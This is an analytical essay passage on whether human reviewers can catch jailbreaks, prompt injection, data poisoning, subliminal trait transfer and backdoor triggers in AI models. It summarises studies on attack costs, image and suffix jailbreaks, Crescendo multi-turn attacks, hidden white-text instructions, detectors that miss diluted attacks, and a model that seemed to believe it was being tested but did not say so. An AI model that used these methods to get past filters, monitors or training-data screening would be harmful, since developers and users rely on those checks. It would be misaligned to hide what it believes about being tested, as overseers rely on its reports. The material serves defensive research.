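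The effort needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the model and the subject of the request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, Davies (2025) said that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Requests about biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a similar 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, and weaknesses in every system the institute tested.

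By July 2026, some models had become much more expensive to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)* measures the gap described earlier in dollars, by estimating the cost of reliably jailbreaking each model for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were both at least $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were far cheaper to jailbreak, and the highest estimate for any model was more than a hundred times the lowest.

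An attacker who can choose between models, or who wants help with a subject that developers guard less closely than biology, therefore has little need for exotic methods. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes people with no technical training getting past safeguards on text and image generators using only careful wording. Exotic methods matter most for the best-protected models and the most dangerous subjects.

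### Models that accept images

Many current models accept images as well as text, so attackers can use the kind of faint changes to an image that fool classifiers. If a single image could jailbreak every model on every request, and nobody could see anything wrong with it, it would be close to what the argument about imperceptible features describes.

Researchers at first had trouble making such images work on more than one model. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models (2024)* describes tests on over 40 models that handle images and text. Universal image jailbreaks that worked broadly across them were very hard to find, although text suffixes and attacks on image classifiers had transferred more easily. One suggested explanation was that images give the search too much freedom, so it finds one that works only on the model being attacked.

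*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models (2026)* supports that explanation. It attributes the earlier failures to images that overfitted the model used to make them, and reports that a more constrained search produced images that worked across requests and models. The overfitted images count against premise 1. They resemble the bugs that Nakkiran built for classifiers, which exploited one network but were useless for training a new one. Images that transfer are more likely to use something the models share, but whether a person would notice the attack depends on how much of the picture it changes.

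Published success rates can also exaggerate what an attacker gains. Liu and Lao (2026) point out in *VisInject* that many tests count an attack as successful if the model's answer changes at all, even if the answer leaves out what the attacker wanted, such as a particular web address. They therefore measured separately whether the answer changed and whether it included the attacker's intended content.

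The researchers chose seven target messages, such as a web address or a piece of misinformation, and used open models to search for an image that would produce each one. They converted the results into faint changes and added these to seven ordinary pictures. They then asked four open models harmless questions about the original and altered pictures, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers.

| Outcome | Share of pairs (%) |
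|---|---|
| Answer measurably changed | 66.4 |
| Answer changed substantially or completely, as judged by another AI model | 46.6 |
| Any trace of the attacker's message | 0.756 |
| The message word for word, or nearly so | 0.030 |

The bottom row amounts to two pairs. BLIP-2 never changed its answers, even though the search had used it. The other three models changed theirs in at least 99% of pairs. The few messages that got through appeared mostly with screenshots and documents, where a model might normally read out an address or an account number.

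The low rates are partly due to the method, since Liu and Lao found that converting the image into faint changes erased some of the message. They also cite earlier work in which changes of a single level out of 255 made a model's captions include an address chosen by the attacker. No one could see a change that small, so attackers can control a model's output precisely through invisible changes in some conditions, but a high rate of disrupted answers isn't enough to show that they can.

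A jailbreak falls between the two outcomes. The attacker needs a coherent reply to a harmful request, though it doesn't have to contain particular words. Making a model describe a photograph of a dog as a jumble of text fragments doesn't achieve that.

Liu and Lao changed pixels by up to 16 levels, and the detection studies described earlier suggest that people would often notice this. Premises 1 and 2 are again hardest to satisfy together, because researchers have not shown any clearly imperceptible attack on these models to be universal.

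Attackers can also put readable text in a picture. Liu and Lao cite a method that writes the forbidden request into an image. The method succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models. GPT-Red produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with the attacker's web address printed on it. Anyone who looked at either picture could read the text, so these attacks work only when nobody looks or when the text seems to belong there.

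### Why gibberish is rare in the catalogues

A catalogue contains only what testers tried and chose to submit, and there are several reasons they might not have tried gibberish. So we can't conclude from two strings in 28 that attacks people can't read are a minor problem.

Attacks written in ordinary words take fewer queries to find. Nasr and colleagues report that the standard search for a 20-token suffix uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in total. Their own search, which used a language model to write and revise its attacks, typically needed between 13 and 110 queries when it succeeded. The tasks differed, and an attacker can run the longer search on a private copy of an open model, but the suffix then has to transfer to the target model. Wallace and colleagues list poor transfer, the number of queries and the frequent need for access to a model's internals as weaknesses of such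 searches.

Nasr and colleagues used the token search against only one of the 12 defences because they consider it unreliable. It succeeded 96% of the time against that defence, compared with 98% for an attacker model that writes sentences.

The rules of a test can also exclude gibberish. When training GPT-Red to write jailbreaks, OpenAI rejected any that didn't resemble a plausible conversation with a user. Nasr and colleagues' competition deducted a point for every token, which discourages long ciphers and padding. Attackers built from language models also tend to write in natural language. These attacks are therefore readable partly because of how the tests were designed.

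Filters may be another cause, since some look for improbable text. In Zhu and colleagues' test, the older kind of suffix almost never got past such a filter. But those suffixes came from an existing collection, and suffixes from a new search aimed at the same filter might have done better, as the other random-looking string did.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a token search and a sentence-writing attacker the same budget against the same model, once with the filter on and once with it off. If gibberish did as well as sentences only when the filter was off, the filter would explain why gibberish is rare. If gibberish did worse both times, the difficulty of finding gibberish that works would be the better explanation, and gibberish would probably stay rare for as long as plain wording worked. That could change for the models that now resist plain wording.

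## What reviewers can catch in prompts and answers

The most successful attack in Anthropic's catalogue counts against premise 3, that human review works only if the reviewer perceives the feature that drives the model's behaviour. The attack puts a meaningless string beside a harmful question, and a reviewer can skip the string and read the question. Reviewers can also catch attacks they don't understand by stopping prompts that look odd, judging the answer alone, or removing the odd part and running the request again.

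### Noticing that an input is odd

This check suits attacks that people can see but can't interpret. Of the 28 jailbreaks in the catalogue, 22 involve a cipher, partly coded text or a random-looking string. Most of these would probably look out of place even to someone who couldn't understand them.

A reviewer checking a prompt cannot catch a change too faint to see, and such a change may even slightly bias the reviewer's own judgement. The reviewer will also miss white text until software displays it, and has no reason to stop a harmless-looking sentence such as the remark about cats.

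The main drawback of human review is false alarms. Readers who looked for altered film and service reviews also suspected many unaltered ones. Gibberish should be easier to spot than a swapped adjective, but harmless prompts can also look like gibberish when they contain error logs, chemical names or languages the reviewer doesn't know. Detection software makes similar mistakes. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) describes earlier work in which detectors often flagged harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, such as "ignore" and "system".

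### Judging the answer

If a model explains how to build a weapon, a reviewer can see the problem without knowing how the attacker got the explanation. Reviewing the answer can therefore work for all four senses of "perceive", provided the harm is visible in it.

Reviewing answers is especially useful when the prompts look innocent. Crescendo, an automated attack, begins with harmless questions and gradually narrows the subject until the model supplies something it should have refused. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) ran it against Llama 3.1 8B with 200 harmful goals. It succeeded 149 times, after about three user messages on average, and the other 51 runs stopped because they reached a limit on prompt length.

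Sheta and colleagues then gave two automated detectors only the user's side of the successful conversations. Neither rated these messages as more suspicious than ordinary chats, and in most settings both rated them as less suspicious. The attacker's messages were neutral and formal, and the dangerous material usually appeared only in the model's answers. People who read just the prompts might miss these attacks too, though the study didn't test this. Anyone who read the answers would see the dangerous material.

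Reviewers can't catch a harmful answer by reading it if it looks like a good one. A journal editor who receives a favourable AI-written review can't tell from the review that the manuscript contained an instruction in white type. A model steered towards option A gives an answer that looks normal to anyone who doesn't already know the right answer. An attacker can also split a harmful task into pieces and get an innocent-looking answer to each.

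A reviewer may never see an answer affected by a rare trigger. If a planted trigger appears in one conversation in 100,000, someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen answers has about a 1% chance of seeing an affected answer. For a 95% chance, they would have to read about 300,000.

Some attacks, including several ciphers in Anthropic's catalogue, make the model encode its answer. A reviewer can treat an unexplained code as suspicious in itself, but this again causes false alarms, since people have honest reasons to ask for encoded text.

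Reviewers may also read an answer too late to prevent harm. Sheta and colleagues point out that someone may already have read, logged or copied a harmful answer before anyone judges it. An AI agent's answer may also run code, overwrite files or send a command to another service, so reviewers need to check an agent's proposed actions before it carries them out. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions as well as its outputs and other evidence.

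### Running the request again

A reviewer who suspects part of a prompt can test it by deleting it. If *r* is the request and *s* is the suspicious part, its effect is

effect(*s*) = P(harmful answer | *r* + *s*) − P(harmful answer | *r*)

Here P is the probability of a harmful answer, which the reviewer estimates by running each version several times. If the model refuses the plain request ten times out of ten but complies eight times out of ten when the string is present, the reviewer can tell that the string is responsible, even without understanding it.

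Deleting the suspicious part and rerunning the model works best when that part is separate from the request, as a suffix is. It also works on the string that gets past Anthropic's filter, but the reviewer has to rerun the filter as well as the model. A cipher encodes the request itself, so deleting it leaves nothing to test, and the reviewer has to decode it instead.

Reviewers can detect a sentence's unpredictable effect if they think to test the prompt without it, but detecting a weak effect takes many runs. If a sentence raised a model's error rate from 2% to 4%, a reviewer would need more than 1,000 runs with the sentence and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. A jailbreak that turns reliable refusal into reliable compliance can be detected in a handful of runs.

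Sheta and colleagues describe a defence called SmoothLLM, which flags a prompt if random edits to it change the model's behaviour, so nobody has to pick out the odd part. It should catch many garbled prompts, since changing a single token broke most of those that Cherepanova and Zou tested. It should be less effective against role-play and invented company policies, because ordinary language still makes sense with a few letters wrong.

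Random flips, crops and colour shifts undid most of the altered-image attacks built to exploit bugs, but hardly any of the standard ones. Random edits therefore seem most useful against attacks for which premise 1 is false. To check for hidden text, the reviewer can give the model an image of the page instead of the file and see whether the answer changes.

Rerunning an agent's task could send a second email or make a second payment, so reviewers have to rerun it in a copy of the environment where actions have no real effect.

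### A million prompts and 100 jailbreaks

These checks take time, and reviewers can apply them only to the prompts they see. In a made-up but plausible case, a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which are jailbreaks. A filter catches 95% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts.

The filter passes on 95 jailbreaks and 1% of the 999,900 harmless prompts, which is 9,999. Reviewers receive 10,094 cases, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. In general, the share of flagged prompts that are real attacks is

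share = *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of all prompts that are attacks, *c* is the share of attacks the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless prompts it flags.

| Harmless prompts wrongly flagged (%) | Cases for review | Real jailbreaks among them | Real share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 1,095 | 95 | 8.7 |
| 0.01 | 195 | 95 | 49 |

One person spending two minutes on each case in the top row would need about 42 eight-hour days to review them all. Even reviewers who were right 99% of the time would confirm 94 of the jailbreaks but mistake about 100 harmless prompts for jailbreaks, so more than half of the users they acted against would be innocent.

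This calculation does not depend on what people can perceive. Even if the reviewers understood every prompt perfectly, they would still have too many to read, and they would never see the five jailbreaks that the filter missed.

Akinrele and Gowda make the same point about real services, where harmless prompts vastly outnumber attacks and even a modest rate of false alarms can make a filter unusable. They discuss having a filter that uses little compute pass doubtful cases to a model that uses more, or to people. If a second filter had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, reviewers would receive about 190 cases, 90 of them real attacks. Filters that react to the same suspicious words won't make independent mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

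### Filters for improbable text

Some of the early filters against gibberish suffixes automated what a reviewer does when a prompt looks odd. They used a language model to calculate how surprising each token was, given the ones before it. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*t*ᵢ | earlier tokens))

where *n* is the number of tokens and *t*ᵢ is the *i*-th one. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Suffixes from an automated search tend to score far higher than normal writing.

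A long prompt can hide an adversarial suffix from a filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt. If 180 tokens have a probability of 1 in 20 each and a 20-token suffix has a probability of 1 in 5,000 per token, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 35. An unusual but legitimate prompt could easily score that high. The suffix by itself has a perplexity of 5,000, so a filter that checks short stretches separately will find it.

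Sheta and colleagues describe the measure as a signal that takes little computation and requires no changes to the model. But it does not detect attacks written in fluent language, which now make up much of what testers use. An attacker can also make the search for prompts favour more probable wording, though this made garbled prompts less effective in the study that included the prompt about stars.

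### Detectors that read a model's internal activity

Other tools look inside the model for signs that people can't get from the text. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, tested one on eight small open models. For each layer, they arranged the activations in a three-dimensional table *X*, with one dimension for prompts, one for token positions and one for the numbers that represent each token. They then approximated the table as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

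*X*[*i*, *t*, *d*] ≈ Σ *a*ᵣ[*i*] · *b*ᵣ[*t*] · *c*ᵣ[*d*], for *r* = 1 to 20

Each prompt gets 20 numbers, each measuring how strongly one pattern is present in it. A simple classifier trained on these numbers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, often from the early layers onwards.

It is less clear what the classifier detected. Three of the models had only learned to continue text and had no safety training, so the jailbreaks had no refusals to overcome. The jailbreaks were also mostly role-play and blunt instructions to drop all rules, with no suffixes from automated search. The classifier may have detected only a writing style that a person would also recognise. Kadali and Papalexakis don't compare it with a classifier given only the text, which would have tested this.

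They also used the signal to interfere with attacks, by making a model skip any layer where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. They tested this on a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose refusals had already been removed, so that its own safety training couldn't explain the results. The method stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, including cases where the answer broke off or turned into nonsense, and 94 of 100 harmless prompts still got a proper answer. At that rate, a service would spoil about 60,000 answers for every million harmless prompts.

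Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked used role-play, with instructions repeated throughout the prompt. Kirch and colleagues had already found that probes trained on some kinds of attack were unreliable on others. Still, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both found probes of this general kind useful enough to build into their safeguards.

### Long conversations

The detector that Sheta and colleagues studied most closely, GradSafe, uses a different internal signal. It pairs a prompt with the reply "Sure" and calculates how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. This list of changes is called a gradient. GradSafe then measures how closely the gradient points in the same direction as the average for known harmful prompts:

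score = cos(gradient for this prompt, average gradient for harmful prompts)

GradSafe was designed for single prompts. Sheta and colleagues applied it to 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks, scoring every run of one or more consecutive user messages and keeping the highest score in each conversation. They measured how often a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

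On runs of three messages, GradSafe scored 0.98 when the harmless conversations came from a language model asked to chat about subjects such as cooking and travel. It scored 0.76 when they were 2,000 real conversations with chatbots. A threshold that wrongly flagged 9% of the artificial conversations flagged 91% of the real ones. The artificial conversations were polished, on topic and mostly only two messages long, so the detector had few chances to raise a false alarm. Some of the real conversations counted as harmless contained jailbreak templates, so a few of those alarms were arguably justified.

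The table shows scores against the real conversations.

| Attack and model | One message at a time | Three messages | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful Crescendo attacks, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Written by people, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

More context made the detector worse on Llama. In conversations with at least seven user messages, it scored 0.86 when given one message at a time and 0.74 when given the whole conversation. Sheta and colleagues suggest that the harmless messages dilute the signal, much as ordinary words dilute the perplexity of a suffix. Dilution doesn't explain the result on Qwen, where the detector scored best on the whole conversation, although that score still wasn't good.

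Even at its best setting, the detector would flag more conversations than reviewers could handle. When Sheta and colleagues allowed it to flag 10% of real harmless conversations, it caught 51% of the attacks. In the example with a million prompts, it would raise roughly 100,000 false alarms and catch 51 jailbreaks.

### Turning activations into words

A score tells reviewers that something resembles an attack but not what the model is doing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that produces sentences instead. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of activations in text. Another copy learns to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The two train together, and the only goal is to make the reconstruction match the original:

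minimise ‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

where *h* is the list of activations, *V* turns it into text and *R* turns the text back into activations.

The descriptions became more informative during this training, although it doesn't directly reward them for being clear or true. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. A reviewer who read only the model's answers would have seen no sign of this belief.

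Developers increasingly want such tools because written answers and reasoning are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly for this reason, Anthropic's interpretability team has spent the past year moving from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey argues that the loss of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations.

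### Faithful explanations that people can understand

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that tools like these cannot give explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people while models use non-robust features. If a classifier relies on a pattern that means nothing to people, an explanation must either include the pattern and be incomprehensible or omit it and misdescribe the classifier. Forcing explanations to look sensible would only hide what the model uses, so developers have to address the problem in training.

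This could happen with the translated activations. A description can omit a component that is one-tenth as long as the full activation vector and at right angles to the rest, and still account for 99% of the vector's squared length. Training would barely penalise the omission, even if the missing component determined whether the model refused. The two copies could also learn to use certain words as a code, so that a sentence helps reconstruct the activations without meaning what it appears to mean. Agreement with other methods makes either problem less likely in the cases the researchers checked, but it can't rule out omissions elsewhere.

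The claim is too strong as a general rule, though. The refusal signal is non-robust by the 2019 definition because a suffix can reverse it, yet people understand what it represents. An explanation such as "This suffix weakened the signal that normally leads to a refusal" can therefore be both faithful and meaningful. The claim applies much better to the meaningless pixel patterns that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, and to the question of why one string of tokens weakens the signal when a similar string doesn't.

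Reviewers usually don't need to answer that question. If a model always refuses a request without a certain string and always complies when the string is added, that pattern is a true and understandable account of what the string does. The account is incomplete, but it is enough to justify blocking the prompt. Premise 3 is therefore false as a general claim about prompts and answers. It does hold for a reviewer who sees only a normal-looking prompt, or only an answer whose harm isn't visible, and who has no reason to rerun anything.

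### The legal duty of human oversight

European law doesn't require overseers to perceive every feature either. The AI Act's current rule on human oversight, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and overrule the output or stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that people tend to trust machines too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this requirement doesn't deal adequately with the design and working conditions that cause overreliance. The rule does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring,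 and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Even after those dates, much of companies' review of chatbot traffic will fall outside the rule, since a general chatbot is not high-risk merely because someone can jailbreak it.

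## What reviewers can catch in training data

A reviewer who is suspicious of a prompt can run it again without the odd part, and can often recognise a harmful answer. Training data has no visible effect until a model learns from it, so a reviewer who reads it beforehand has to guess what it will do. The argument against human review therefore looks strongest for training data, and the best evidence for it comes from experiments where models learned preferences from lists of numbers.

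### A preference passed on through numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire traits of its teacher that appear nowhere in the text, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the study in 2026.

In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the main experiment:

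1. Tell a model to love a certain animal, then have it continue 30,000 number sequences.
2. Discard everything that isn't a properly formatted list of numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same model on those lists.
4. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal.

A control student learned from lists that the same model wrote without the instruction, so a consistent difference between the two students should come from the instruction.

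*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) recounts that in the original study, student models chose owls 48 percentage points more often than before when their teacher model favored owls. The largest effects in the replication involved politicians. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump 78% of the time after training on numbers from a teacher that favored him, compared with about 0.06% for the control. But Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored them, and another model, Ministral 8B, hardly changed.

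Cloud and colleagues also tried teachers that gave malicious answers. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, students trained on these teachers' numbers were more likely to give dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Ordinary English can have the same effect. Gisler, He and Qiu told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. Another model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student model trained on the rest chose dolphins 19 points more often than one trained on neutral paraphrases, and the gap was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals, though, and the checks on meaning relied mostly on AI judges.

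### Why the starting point matters

The original experiments worked only when teacher and student were very similar, for instance when both came from the same base model. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a theorem from the 2025 paper that helps explain this. If teacher and student start with the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher.

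A simplified version of the reasoning fits in two lines. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change *d*. On a given input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*, where *J* records how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes a small step of size *η* to reduce the squared difference, then

step = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

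*d* · step = *η*‖*Jd*‖² ≥ 0

The second line can't be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. This guarantee doesn't hold for a student with a different starting point, because its *J* is different.

The theorem doesn't predict how much of a trait the student acquires over thousands of training steps. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher that was only instructed to love owls, because that teacher has the same parameters as the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) suggests treating the teacher's numbers as a fingerprint of the instruction, because with enough data no other instruction would explain them equally well.

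Premise 1, that effective attacks work through features the model has learned, is doubtful here. In ordinary data, the frequency of 738 in a list doesn't predict anything about owls. The link seems to depend largely on how related models happen to store information, so it resembles Buckner's artefacts more than the faint but useful signals in the mislabelled-looking pictures of Ilyas and colleagues. A fondness for owls is also not a jailbreak or a trigger.

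### How far the effect reaches

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a frozen model, and vanished when they trained all of the model's parameters. However, Hu and colleagues produced the effect in previously unaffected models by changing the training method, so the effect's absence doesn't prove that the data is clean.

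Complicated traits at first seemed impossible to pass on. In April, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reported that the usual method clearly passed on a simple preference in only one of four models, and failed to pass on a phrase such as "AI is superior to humans". By October, *Beyond Owls* (2026) had shown that a skill and a trigger could be passed on. The skill transfer raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%, and the trigger made the student answer in French after a woman's name. Some of these transfers used far more data than the animal experiments, or gave the student the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens as well as its text. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the basic effect to models that handle images.

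A teacher model may be able to pass on a preference without writing any text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a biased model did this just by judging which of two answers was better. Someone auditing its labels would see only which answer it chose from each pair.

### What inspection of the data finds

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists. It scored the panda-lover's list higher than the control about 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at picking out the ones linked to a trait.

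These tests examine one list or number at a time. If the 53% reflects a real difference and the lists are independent, the average score over 10,000 of them would separate the two datasets almost perfectly, just as the 10,000 weak numbers in the earlier example identified a label when added together. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) supports this. It replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher began a list with each number. In very small models, this kept 40 to 92% of the effect, which means that much of the signal was in the overall frequencies, and no single list reveals those.

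A reviewer would need software to count the frequencies and a clean dataset for comparison, and would still know only that the two datasets differ. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports traces of the trait in a model's internal response to the data, but acknowledges that the researchers would probably not have recognised them without knowing the answer.

*From Data to Behavior* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing human reviewers. People and language models screened training examples for any connection to four subjects, and the researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on what remained. They also tried to forecast the result by adding the data's average activations to those of the model before this training.

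| Favourite named (% of answers) | Before training | After ordinary data | After screened, biased data | Forecast for biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |

(The researchers recorded small changes after ordinary training as no change.)

Screening clearly failed for Reagan. The forecasts came close for pandas and the UK, greatly understated the effect for Reagan and got the direction wrong for New York. Even these results overstate the forecasts' accuracy, because the researchers tried several strengths for the added activations and reported the best result, which a developer who didn't yet know the outcome couldn't do.

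Other software has done better. Hu and colleagues search for the instruction *s* that makes the teacher's responses *y* to the prompts *x* most probable:

minimise the average of −log P(*y* | *x*, *s*)

The researchers first find a list of numbers that works as an instruction to the model, then ask the model to put it into words and keep the sentences that best fit the data. On datasets of numbers from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, this method named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. Of the eight existing methods they tried, one named the animal in 7 runs and the rest never did. One recovered instruction describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The method also worked on datasets that had failed to change student models. So people could read the trait, but only after a computer had extracted it from the data.

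The problem extends beyond harmless preferences. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) and *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training data can pass screening.

### Planted triggers that look like ordinary features

A reviewer can also see a trigger without being able to tell that someone planted it. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about the data or the attack, planted triggers are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features.

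To demonstrate this, they added hats to some of the cat pictures in a training set and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the set were then more likely to label a picture of something else "cat" if it contained a hat. Every label in the training set was correct, and the pictures were at least somewhat realistic. A reviewer who noticed the hats couldn't tell whether an attacker had added them or people had photographed cats wearing hats.

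Some triggers arise without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make a classifier trained on the standard ImageNet dataset label it "tennis ball", and antlers have a similar effect on classifiers trained to recognize deer. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that most kinds of planted trigger have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

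Existing defences therefore rest on assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues describe how each can fail. Some defences look for examples that stand apart in a model's activations, but an attacker who knows this can make them blend in. Others rely on the trigger being small or making the model worse on clean data, and an attacker can avoid both. A third group requires every feature a model needs to be too common for an attacker to imitate, which is unrealistic because many useful features are rare.

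This rules out a detector that works on every possible dataset, but not human judgement, because people bring plenty of assumptions with them. A reviewer who finds a red square in the corner of 500 dog pictures knows that squares aren't part of dogs. Hats in cat pictures are harder to judge, but the reviewer can ask whether the model should treat a hat as evidence of a cat. It shouldn't, and the same remedy, such as adding pictures of other animals in hats, applies whoever put the hats there.

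Planted triggers fit premise 1 well because they predict the label in the training data. Premise 2, that people can't perceive the feature, is false when the trigger is a hat. Reviewers struggle instead to know which of the thousands of visible regularities in a large dataset the model will rely on.

### Race in X-rays

Models can learn to predict a patient's race from medical scans without anyone having planted a signal. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race. Given chest X-rays from one patient in a racial group and one outside it, a model gave the first patient the higher score for that group 91 to 99% of the time, even at hospitals whose images it had not trained on.

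The researchers couldn't find out how the models did it. Body-mass index alone scored only 55% on the same measure, the patients' diagnoses at most 61%, and a combination of age, sex, disease and build about 65%. The models usually did almost as well with one-ninth of the image as with all of it. They still did well after a filter removed so much structure that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the image was an X-ray.

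There is less evidence about what people can see. Gichoya and colleagues refer to a widespread belief among radiologists that identifying race from a scan is almost impossible, which is weaker evidence than a test in which radiologists scored at chance. *RadDiff* (2026) points out that radiologists have no training in the task. They might improve with feedback on a few hundred scans.

*RadDiff*, which describes in words how sets of scans differ, attributes the models' success at recognising race largely to non-biological causes, such as how staff took the images. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that models still recognised race when all the scans came from one hospital or one type of equipment. If *RadDiff* is right, reviewers could learn to spot some of the cues once software had described them.

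Gichoya and colleagues doubted that anyone could remove the information from scans. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, agree that the cues are spread across the whole image. But they found that cropping the image to a box around the lungs made diagnostic models rely less on those cues, without making the diagnoses worse. Both can be true, since a model may stop using a cue that is still present.

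A person checking these scans and their diagnoses one by one would probably never suspect that a model could learn race from them. But Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had already compared classifiers' error rates between groups and found that sick patients from under-served groups were more often labelled healthy. Premise 3, that review works only if the reviewer perceives the feature, fails here because an error rate reveals the harm without showing which pixels caused it. The comparison was possible only because the datasets recorded patients' demographics, and Gichoya and colleagues recommend that more datasets do so.

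### Checks that don't depend on reading the data

Knowing where data came from helps most with subliminal learning. Gisler and colleagues suggest that developers track the origin of their data and test the model that generated it. Developers can also check whether that model shares a base with the one in training, and avoid that combination because it carries most of the risk. But Hu and colleagues cite work in which traits also passed between different models when the prompts covered many subjects. Gisler and colleagues note that hints of the trait survived the filtering in that case, so a careful reader could find them.

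Knowing where the data came from can also supply the assumption that Khaddaj and colleagues say every defence needs. Pictures of cats in hats are more suspicious if they all come from one anonymous contributor. Knowing the source doesn't help with the X-rays, which came from real hospitals and patients.

Testing the trained model catches only what testers think to ask about, and even the right question can miss. Nobody would normally ask a coding assistant about its favourite animal, for example. Nief and colleagues trained a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a standing instruction that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time when asked for its favourite animal under the same instruction, but only 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default instruction. The untrained model's figure was 8.9%, so a tester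 who used the default instruction would have concluded that the data had reduced the student's preference for wolves.

Side effects sometimes give testers another chance to notice a problem. In the replication with Qwen, for example, valid one-word answers to the animal question fell from about 99% to about 50%. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining audits after training with methods that look inside the model.

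The third check is to train one model with the suspect data and another without it, then compare them. This is the training-data version of deleting part of a prompt and running it again:

effect(*D*) = behaviour after training with *D* − behaviour after training with a matched substitute

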